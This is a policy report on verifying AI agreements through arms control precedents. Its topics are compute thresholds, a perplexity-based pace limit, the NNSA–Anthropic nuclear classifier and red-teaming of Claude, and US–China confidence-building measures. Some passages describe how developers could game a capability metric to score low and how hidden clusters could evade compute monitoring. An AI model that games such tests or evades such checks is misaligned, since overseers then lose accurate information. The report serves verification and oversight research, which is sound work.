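Three of the RAND paper's five authors work at RAND and one at the University of Bristol. The fifth, Miles Brundage, works at a research institute devoted to AI verification and also helped write the Oxford report. The team started from a framework that the IAEA uses and took the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. They read widely on arms control, but the 18 experts they interviewed came from computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. The international relations experts may know a lot about arms control, but the list does not mention inspectors or negotiators.

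The Oxford report has 27 authors, two of them at institutes known mainly for work on weapons. Yanliang Pan, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, is listed eighth, and Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is twenty-first. The order roughly reflects contribution. Most of the others work at universities or AI governance institutes. These affiliations suggest that researchers in the field learn about arms control mostly by reading, though some may have worked on it earlier in their careers.

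This may explain the habit Panda and McKeon noticed of confusing checks inside a state with checks between rivals. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* goes through the agency's tools one by one. The IAEA is a reasonable place to start even for a pact between rivals, because AI chips are civilian goods in commercial buildings, and checking them is closer to auditing a nuclear power plant than to counting warheads on a missile.

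### A limit of 10²⁷ operations

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in training, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the limit in about 289 days. A state that hid 10,000 such chips would need about eight years.

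Eight years sounds safe, but a lower limit changes the result a great deal:

| Limit | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

The lower rows matter because of figures that Anthropic released in December 2026. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were ahead of anything else available. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could perform that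 many operations in less than a year, and a cluster of that size is at or below the smallest that Baker and colleagues designed their checks for.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements based on monitoring compute. Another user replied that "most" models leaves room for Anthropic's strongest ones to have used more. If they did, a limit on compute could still restrain the leaders for a while, but it would do less to stop others from catching up.

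AI researchers have to estimate what a model trained with 10²⁷ operations could do, and how fast the compute needed for the same result is falling. Suppose a training run would take a cheat eight years on 10,000 hidden chips. If the compute needed halved every year, the cheat could wait three years and then finish the run in one, for a total of four years, or less with newer chips. AI researchers also know which improvements a limit on training would miss, such as letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers.

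How much cheating matters, and how soon inspectors must catch it, are questions for arms control experts. The answers depend on what a rival could do with the forbidden model and how the other side could respond. If a government needed 180 days to respond, for example by restarting its own programme, inspectors would have to notice a secret run on 100,000 chips within its first 109 days. With 10,000 chips at the original limit, they would have more than seven years, so a slower inspection system may be enough.

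### Compute compared with fissile material

The IAEA answered similar questions for nuclear material. Its significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The one-month goal for detecting diversion is based on how quickly a state could turn such material into a bomb. Physicists could estimate the amount and the time, but setting the standard at one bomb instead of ten was a political choice.

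Similarly, the 10²⁷ limit equals about 79,000 chip-years, the work that 79,000 chips do in a year. But that figure would go out of date much faster than the IAEA's figures for nuclear material. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran, who led the American side of the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, argued that the IAEA's quantities were about eight times too high because a skilled designer can make a bomb from less. The IAEA has kept its figures. With compute needs halving every year, an AI limit would be eight times too high after three years, even if everyone had agreed on it at the start.

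Compute is also harder to recheck than plutonium, which an inspector can weigh again if last year's accounts are in doubt. A chip looks the same after running a forbidden program, which is why so many proposals depend on logs. A trained model can also run in thousands of copies, whereas a stolen significant quantity of nuclear material makes one bomb.

Nuclear accounting shows that a small percentage error can hide a large loss when the total is large. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, with accounts accurate to 1 percent, could lose 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without the loss showing in its books. A country with ten million AI chips and equally accurate records could lose track of 100,000, enough to reach the 10²⁷ limit in 289 days. Nuclear inspectors therefore use cameras and seals as well as accounts, and Baker and colleagues' layers follow the same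 principle.

Some security analysts reject the comparison with arms control altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control do not fit it (NIPP 2026). Its strongest evidence is that countries compete over compute, factories, talent and energy rather than over a stock of finished weapons. But nuclear inspectors also monitor an industry with mostly peaceful uses, and some of those inputs can be counted. The objection is stronger against a cap on AI capabilities than against a requirement to announce very large training runs.

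### Three inspections or seven

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the test-ban talks of 1963, in which a technical question became a political one, to introduce three warnings for people who design AI agreements. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, comes from the AI side but has read the arms control literature closely.

The United States had once asked for about 20 inspections a year and had come down to seven. Khrushchev offered three, believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet colleague that two to four would be enough, though Dean denied saying so.

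Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that seismographs record 50 tremors a year that could be either earthquakes or tests, and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site, three inspections have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55 percent chance. A seismologist can calculate these odds and reduce the number of doubtful tremors with better instruments. Whether a 28 percent risk of exposure would deter the Kremlin, and whether the Senate would accept it, are political questions.

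Politicians on both sides of the American debate used the remaining doubt. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, as an American experiment in a salt dome confirmed in 1966. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that would make muffling easiest. Supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed.

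Daley expects the same argument over a limit on compute, where any imaginable way to hide a training run could become a reason to reject the whole agreement. Some of those objections will be right. AI researchers could help by estimating how much time and money each method of hiding would add to a training run, since a method that makes training ten times slower is much less worrying than one that makes it 10 percent slower.

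### Why reassuring access is also dangerous

More inspections would have made a secret test easier to find, but Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would spy. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this problem is the main reason arms control is rare. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see enough to know that its rival is doing the same. But what it sees may also show it where to strike in a war. An agreement is possible only when inspectors can see enough to reassure one side without endangering the other.

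One case is Iraq in the 1990s, where UN inspectors looked for banned weapons and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq's complaints about spying were therefore partly true, though it had lied to the inspectors for years.

Verification reveals fewer unrelated secrets when weapons are separate from other activities. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so a satellite can count silos without revealing much more. A fermenter in a factory could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector must look closely at the factory's business to find out which. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are as easy to find as silos, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a research team and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking a single training run could learn how quickly the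 country can mobilise its chips and which sites do secret work.

The problem can arise even between organisations in the same country that want to cooperate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent part of October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which may be reasonable for the American public but would not satisfy a Chinese government deciding whether to limit its own companies.

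Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a pact in which the United States and China would declare any training run above an agreed size and let a joint body monitor it. Both countries could continue training, and each would get early warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expects a small lead to last. A government that expected to win the race outright would have no reason to join.

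Better monitoring technology might not make such a pact easier, because AI can find secrets in data as well as violations. For example, if inspectors need 60 units of data to be confident and the inspected state is in danger only once they have 70, a deal is possible. If new AI tools let inspectors manage with 40 units but also let them uncover dangerous secrets from 30, it no longer is. The inspected state also has to worry about what a rival's future tools will find in the data it hands over today.

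In Daley's account, these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which raises doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Something like this happened in 1987. The United States had proposed inspecting any suspicious site on short notice under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but backed away from the proposal when Moscow seemed ready to agree, partly because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their secret buildings. The two sides still signed the treaty that December, with inspections limited to listed sites. So the cycle can stop if governments want an agreement enough to accept weaker checks.

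Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the agreed question from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. One obvious way to try this is with the computing methods that Lawfare describes, which prove a result without revealing the data behind it. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six small verification tasks, but Daley calls it a conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state. Daley also suggests that independent teams follow rules agreed in advance to test possible ways of cheating, so that politicians argue over measured risks. Secret panels could handle cheating methods that would be dangerous to publish.

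### Advice from nuclear specialists

Panda and McKeon addressed their September 2026 essay to people working on AI verification. They advised AI researchers to avoid worst-case thinking, take definitions and practical details seriously, prepare the technical work before politicians ask for it, and bring together technical advisers. They also proposed an exchange between experts in arms control and AI.

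Their warning about worst cases seems to conflict with Harack and colleagues' approach, which starts from four pessimistic assumptions. Pessimism helps engineers design a system, because equipment that can cope with many small data centres will also cope with a few large ones. But it does harm if governments refuse to sign an agreement until every worst case is covered, since no system could rule out every case a suspicious official can imagine. New START's inspectors could not have found every hidden warhead in Russia, but both governments still thought the treaty was worth having.

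The nuclear record also supports the advice about details and preparation. Negotiators specified what tape an inspector could carry to prevent disputes at missile bases. An AI treaty will need similarly detailed rules on whether a failed training run counts towards the limit and whether two runs that share data count as one. Daley cites the seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts as an example of preparation, but thinks AI researchers will need much shorter cycles because technology that took 20 years to agree on would be useless by the time it was installed.

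Wan and colleagues, working with a database at Uppsala University, tried to measure how strict verification has been in practice. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features. They gave a weight of 2 each to the number of checking methods and the depth of inspectors' access, and 1.5 each to whether inspections start automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. Independent inspectors and rules on satellites and other national means of monitoring had lower weights.

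START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, although biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than treaties on low-risk ones, but Wan and colleagues found that political conditions explained the exceptions better than the weapons' danger did. Washington and Moscow had similar arsenals and similar reasons to demand access from each other, while agreements among many countries had weaker checks.

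The scores describe what a treaty provides for, not whether it detects violations. INF inspections ended in 2001, and when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, the evidence came from US intelligence services. The team also chose the weights itself, though users can change them in its online tool.

Wan and colleagues expect governments to more readily accept reporting duties and checks that start when an AI model passes some threshold than deep access to models and training data. The pact Daley describes is similar. Their view also suggests that the most ambitious methods in the RAND and Oxford reports would suit two equally worried countries with comparable AI industries better than a treaty among a hundred states. All of these methods need a threshold, and AI companies disagree about what it should be based on.

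### The dispute over perplexity

Verification tools could let the United States and China slow automated AI development without having to "naively trust one another", according to Amodo's account of the July 2026 request from leading figures at the major AI developers. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) raised the question of how anyone would measure their speed.

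On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word fragment. If it gives the correct fragment a probability p, its loss is −ln p, and developers average this loss over a text the model has not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower perplexity means better prediction. On OpenAI's private test, based on its own unpublished computer code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, equivalent to giving the correct fragment a probability of 37 percent. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, equivalent to a probability of 47 percent, OpenAI's models were beginning to solve open problems in mathematics.

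Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits on this number and not pass a limit until they can monitor their models' behaviour to an agreed standard. Publishing the figures helped competitors see where OpenAI stood, but Pachocki decided that shared safety measures were worth that disadvantage.

A clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure. A developer that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the chips could stay under a compute limit, but the model's perplexity would still show how capable it was.

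Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) cites an example from Kaplan's figures in which two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. Kaplan also noted that each company tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI can't be compared with 0.76 at Anthropic.

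Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested other measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to check them. OpenAI's essays do not name an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief.

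Both companies' scientists argued mainly about whether perplexity tracks what a model can do, which is a question for AI researchers. An arms control expert would also ask what happens when a developer wants a bad score. Companies normally try to do well on tests, but a limit would give them a reason to do badly. They could, for example, leave some kinds of text out of the first stage of training and add them later. Rivals would need a shared test that neither had seen in advance. Each could write half of it in secret, and they could run it on both sides' models in the jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

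Arms control experts might also accept a cruder measure than either company wants. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, which was inaccurate but easy to check. For the same reason, the number of chips or the amount of electricity used might be a better measure than a model's loss, even if it is a weaker indicator of what the model can do.

Arms control experts would also recognise Kaplan's worry, quoted in The Rupture Brief, that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, possibly "a more dangerous path". In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, and both then put more warheads on each missile. Later treaties counted warheads as well. To avoid repeating this with AI, negotiators would need a rule that counts both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and AI researchers would have to tell them how much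 of one can replace the other.

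## Nuclear agencies testing AI models with the companies that build them

Limiting what AI models can do would require testers who know which abilities are dangerous. For nuclear weapons, nearly all of those people work for governments and are not allowed to discuss the details. In April 2024, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American nuclear stockpile, began working on this problem. NNSA staff tested whether Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The partners then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag worrying conversations.

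### What each side had to keep secret

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Seeing it requires a security clearance and a work-related reason, and few AI researchers have either. The law can also apply to people with no government connection. In 1979 the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had compiled from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

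An AI company's staff can test its model by asking it how to design a nuclear bomb, but they can't grade the answer without knowing the right one, and working it out themselves may create restricted data. Government weapons experts could grade the answer, but they have no access to the company's unreleased models or its customers' private conversations.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, describes a similar difficulty with nuclear power plants and stores of nuclear material. Its *Research Update* (2026) explains that companies struggle to design tests or decide how much risk is too much without realistic information about threats and weak points.

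### How the partners divided the work

NNSA's experts began by red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet (trying to make it misbehave) in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot programme later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not publish the findings.

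After a year of this, the partners started on the classifier. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, describes the process:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that reads conversations as they happen.
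3. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and the partners repeated the cycle.

Because the prompts were invented, NNSA did not have to read real users' chats and Anthropic did not have to see classified material. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 prompts. Experts from the Energy Department's national laboratories also took part. Anthropic found bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company harder than the engineering.

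The Princeton method for inspecting warheads also lets one side answer a question without revealing its secrets, but it protects them with physics and probability, whereas here an official had to judge which hints were safe to release. Relying on judgment works for subjects that can't be reduced to a matching test, but a mistake in the list of hints could reveal a secret without either partner noticing.

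### What the test figures mean

In the published test, the classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

The approximate number of prompts of each kind can be calculated from these figures. If h is the share of worrying prompts, the errors make up 0.052 × h of the total. This equals 0.038, so h is about 0.73. If the test used 300 prompts, about 220 were worrying and 80 harmless. The lack of false alarms among 80 harmless prompts is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 percent of harmless conversations would still get that result about one time in 20.

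The false alarm rate matters in real use because nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless. Suppose users have a million conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so 99 percent of its alarms would be false. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent for half the alarms to be real. A test with 80 harmless prompts can't distinguish those rates, so Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would leave legitimate discussions alone was stronger than its evidence.

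The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a percentage of Claude's traffic, flagging some conversations that were only about recent events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the results on invented prompts, because the red-teamers weren't writing for this test. But they weren't trying to hide what they were asking about, as a real weapons programme presumably would. Anthropic gave no detection or false alarm rates from deployment.

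### The partnership in 2026

In late February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, one of the department's nuclear weapons laboratories, with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers (Axios, 2026, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*).

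Neither partner appears to have announced whether the nuclear testing has continued. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without a federal contract, because the classifier runs on the company's own traffic. But the company would have trouble updating the list of warning signs or testing new models on classified questions without NNSA.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model in May 2025, Anthropic explained that it left nuclear tests to NNSA and did not publish the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers chemical, biological and cyber risks at length but has no section on nuclear weapons. The testing may have ended, or Anthropic may just have stopped mentioning it. Either way, a dispute over military contracts endangered a nonproliferation project that neither side had complained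 about.

### Other companies and governments

The US government had planned broader testing. In October 2024, President Joe Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave the Energy Department 120 days to seek a way to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through NNSA. The plan included automated tests, a system for human red-teamers, and classified tests that could use restricted data. A standing service like this would depend less on one company's relations with the White House.

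For its o1 model, released in 2024, OpenAI hired nine nuclear and radiological specialists to question a version that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. A senior member of its national security team found the specialists, and the company screened them for government and industry experience. OpenAI acknowledged that working without classified information limited what it could assess. Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership* reported that OpenAI expected the partnership, announced in January 2025, to lead to joint safety work on nuclear risks.

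Commercial technology has since moved closer to nuclear secrets, mostly for reasons other than testing models. By August 2025 OpenAI's reasoning models were running on a classified network at Los Alamos to speed up research, according to NNSA (2025). In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing service, set up with Amazon, for secret restricted data. The Los Alamos project was not meant to test what the models might teach a bomb-maker, but it would make such tests easier, because experts with clearances already have a strong model on a network where they can discuss secrets.

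Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. It is hard to tell how many have done so, partly because the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after careful expert review. No other country's nuclear weapons agency is publicly known to have tested a commercial model in this way, though such work could easily be secret.

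There is some demand within NNSA for more contact with AI developers. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, report what 15 national laboratory experts wanted from the NNSA office that works with other countries on protecting nuclear material. Nearly all of those who answered wanted the office to act as a "translator" between AI developers and nuclear security staff. Only one wanted it to build its own AI tools.

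### Objections and replies

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, has a background in nuclear safety. Khlaaf argued in an October 2025 interview with *Wired* that the testing was inconclusive. If Anthropic never trained Claude on secret nuclear data, the model had no secrets to reveal, so its failure to reveal any doesn't show that NNSA asked the right questions. A classifier based on those questions might miss a real attempt.

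Anthropic replied that it tries to build defences before they are needed. Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, was not very worried about the models of the time either, but thought caution sensible because nobody knew what models could do in five years. A model could also combine public physics papers into something that no single paper contains. This has since become more plausible. Anthropic reports that its September 2026 model is better at "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning". The same report partly supports Khlaaf, however. Experts who tested the model on chemical and biological weapons found errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. A would-be bomb-maker who needed the model's help might not notice such mistakes.

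Outsiders also cannot check the nuclear results, which stay secret. For biology, Anthropic publishes scores, such as 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where it considers anything above 0.80 notable, and the scale its experts used to rate how much the model helped them. It has published nothing comparable about how much Claude could help with a nuclear weapon. Outsiders can examine only what companies publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they were.

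Publishing the nuclear questions would tell a bomb-maker which problems matter. That is a good reason to keep the questions and answers secret, but not every detail of the tests. NNSA could say how many experts tested the model, for how long, and whether it helped them more than a search engine would. A second weapons laboratory could repeat the tests and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions.

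Some nuclear specialists think AI models are not the main danger. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, consider it possible that a terrorist group could build a crude bomb from information that is already public. The material is much harder to get. An American experiment supports the point about public information. In the 1960s, Livermore asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from open literature, and within about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts found credible. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than concentrating on the models.

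But Livermore's amateurs were trained physicists who had years to work. A model that could do their work would help a group that had stolen material but had few experts. The objection weakens the case for the classifier's design more than the case for testing. Case Lackner and Kara expect AI to help attackers mostly with choosing a site and planning the attack, for example by working out a plant's layout from licensing documents and satellite images. A conversation about this need not mention weapons, so a classifier trained to recognise weapons development could miss it.

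Khlaaf also worried that largely unregulated companies would gain access to sensitive national security information. NNSA kept the classified material and released only the list, which addresses much of this concern. But the list still shows which subjects worry American officials, and a thief could now steal it from a company.

The two partners were also doing business with each other. The testing was partly meant to find out how to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). That same month, Anthropic listed the nuclear safeguards, its Pentagon contract and its supply of Claude to Livermore as steps to speed up government use of AI. There is no sign that the business relationship made the tests less rigorous, but the secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell.

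### Whether rival states could use the same methods

The partnership is nonproliferation work within one country rather than arms control, because it puts no limit on American weapons. The agency that examined Claude also maintains American warheads. Both partners wanted the classifier to work, and the American government could legally punish anyone who leaked the secrets. The United States and China could not rely on either condition in a similar joint project.

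The two states share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others, and the Nonproliferation Treaty forbids them to help any other state get one. Each could list its own warning signs, decide which were safe to release, and compare those with the other's. There is a precedent for sharing this kind of safety idea. In 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. He could do this without revealing how the locks worked, and the United States didn't need to check whether the Soviet Union had copied them.

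Checking that a company uses its classifier on every user would be much harder, because a good score on invented prompts would not show the Chinese government that an American company had done so. Anthropic at first ran its classifier on only part of its traffic. China could send test prompts from ordinary accounts at unpredictable times, much as Anthropic's red-teamers did by accident. This would resemble the inspector's random choice in the warhead method and require no access to the company's computers. But users can't see whether a classifier has flagged them, so the company would have to report what it caught. The prompts would also show the Americans what Chinese experts consider dangerous.

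A classifier on a company's servers doesn't cover models that people can download and run. It also can't show what a government does with a separate copy on a classified network, such as the one at Los Alamos. Rival governments could use these methods to keep public chatbots from helping terrorists, but they would need other evidence to check each other's promises not to use AI to design weapons.

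## Workshops between AI companies and weapons specialists, 2023 to 2026

The nuclear-related tests of Claude needed only one agency and one company, but most of the problems that arms control experts and AI researchers share involve many more people, some of them in rival countries. The organisers of three meetings between 2023 and 2026 tried to bring a wider group together. An AI company co-hosted the first meeting, and organisations that work on weapons policy ran the other two.

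### The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop

OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, hosted the first meeting and presumably paid for it. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the proceedings that August as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Ten of the 23 named authors worked for AI companies: five at OpenAI, two at Anthropic, two at Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models, and one at Microsoft. Seven worked at Berkeley and six at policy institutes. People from government also took part, but none of the named authors worked for a government. Some participants chose to remain anonymous.

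Machine learning researchers were a minority even among the company staff. Nathan Lambert and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face built and studied language models, but most of the OpenAI and Anthropic contributors worked on policy. All the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the proceedings do not bind any company.

The participants discussed how general-purpose AI models might lead two countries into a conflict neither wants. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the danger with Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew kept relying on the first identification. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but said nothing because the Aegis system seemed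 more reliable than human judgement. Officers might defer in the same way to a language model that summarises intelligence, and a rival could not easily tell whether a person or a program had made a resulting mistake.

Shoker and colleagues preferred confidence-building measures to a treaty for practical reasons. A few countries or companies can start such measures without long negotiations, then change or drop them as models improve. The measures can also cover software, such as a chatbot that advises a general, that the UN talks on autonomous weapons leave out because it isn't obviously a weapon.

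They also argued that companies can share safety research without revealing how they improve their models' performance. That is true of some research, such as methods for labelling AI-generated images, but less true of tests for dangerous abilities, because a result that shows how much a model helps with a weapon also shows how capable the model is. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's 2026 assessment, which suggests that companies see this problem too.

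### Seven measures and their Cold War models

The participants proposed seven measures. Shoker and colleagues mention hotlines, foreign observers at military exercises and exchanges of data on troop movements as precedents. The table also lists some less similar precedents.

| Measure | Closest Cold War practice | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 | The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents |
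| Incident sharing | The US-Soviet agreement of 1971 on reporting nuclear accidents | Public databases collect press reports, and the new channel may carry official ones |
| System cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results | Exchanges of data on troops and weapons | Leading American companies publish them with new models |
| Content provenance and watermarks, which show where an image, recording or text came from | Signed data from unattended seismic stations | Some companies label AI output, and China has required labels since September 2025 |
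| Collaborative red-teaming | Foreign observers at military exercises | American and British government institutes have tested models together, but no American and Chinese agencies are known to have done so |
| Table-top exercises, in which people act out a crisis | War games, which each side usually played alone | No official US-Chinese exercise on AI is publicly known |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | The seismologists' exchange of recordings | Researchers publish many tests, and Washington expects to exchange testing practices with Beijing |

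Some of these measures had begun before the workshop. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and two public databases were already collecting reports of AI incidents.

System cards also provide much less assurance than the Cold War data exchanges did. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, states reported their own tanks and aircraft, and foreign inspectors could count them. A company writes a system card about its own product, and Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often can't check the results. They wanted cards for military models to describe how operators might rely too much on the models, which would help other countries interpret an accident. No armed force appears to publish such cards for its rivals to read.

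Content provenance has a precedent in seismic monitoring. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories worked out how a station inside a foreign country could sign its data so that the host could not fake readings showing no seismic activity. The workshop's participants worried about impersonation. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling soldiers to surrender. Shoker and colleagues expected fakes that could hold a conversation, which could make a leader doubt whether the voice on a hotline was real. A modern hotline would therefore need a way to prove the speaker's identity.

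Incident sharing depends on knowing what to report, which the 1971 agreement specifies. Each side must tell the other immediately about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and about unidentified objects that its missile warning system detects, if either could lead to nuclear war. It must also give advance notice of certain missile launches. The workshop did not produce a similar list for AI. Participants distinguished between a model that shows a dangerous new ability and people who misuse a model on a large scale, but did not decide which cases should be reported. They also did not settle why a company would report its own failures, or how it could do so without exposing trade secrets and customers' data.

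### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Three years later, in September 2026, the United States and China took up the first measure on the list when the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). The two sides also held their first talks on AI within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats from both countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

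President Xi Jinping then visited Washington. On 26 September, the Chinese and US governments announced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue on AI, with the next session due in November. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Lonergan does not count the dialogue or the channel as arms control, because neither limits AI or includes any verification. But both fit the definition of a confidence-building measure. How much confidence they build will depend on details that the governments had not published by mid-November, including who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

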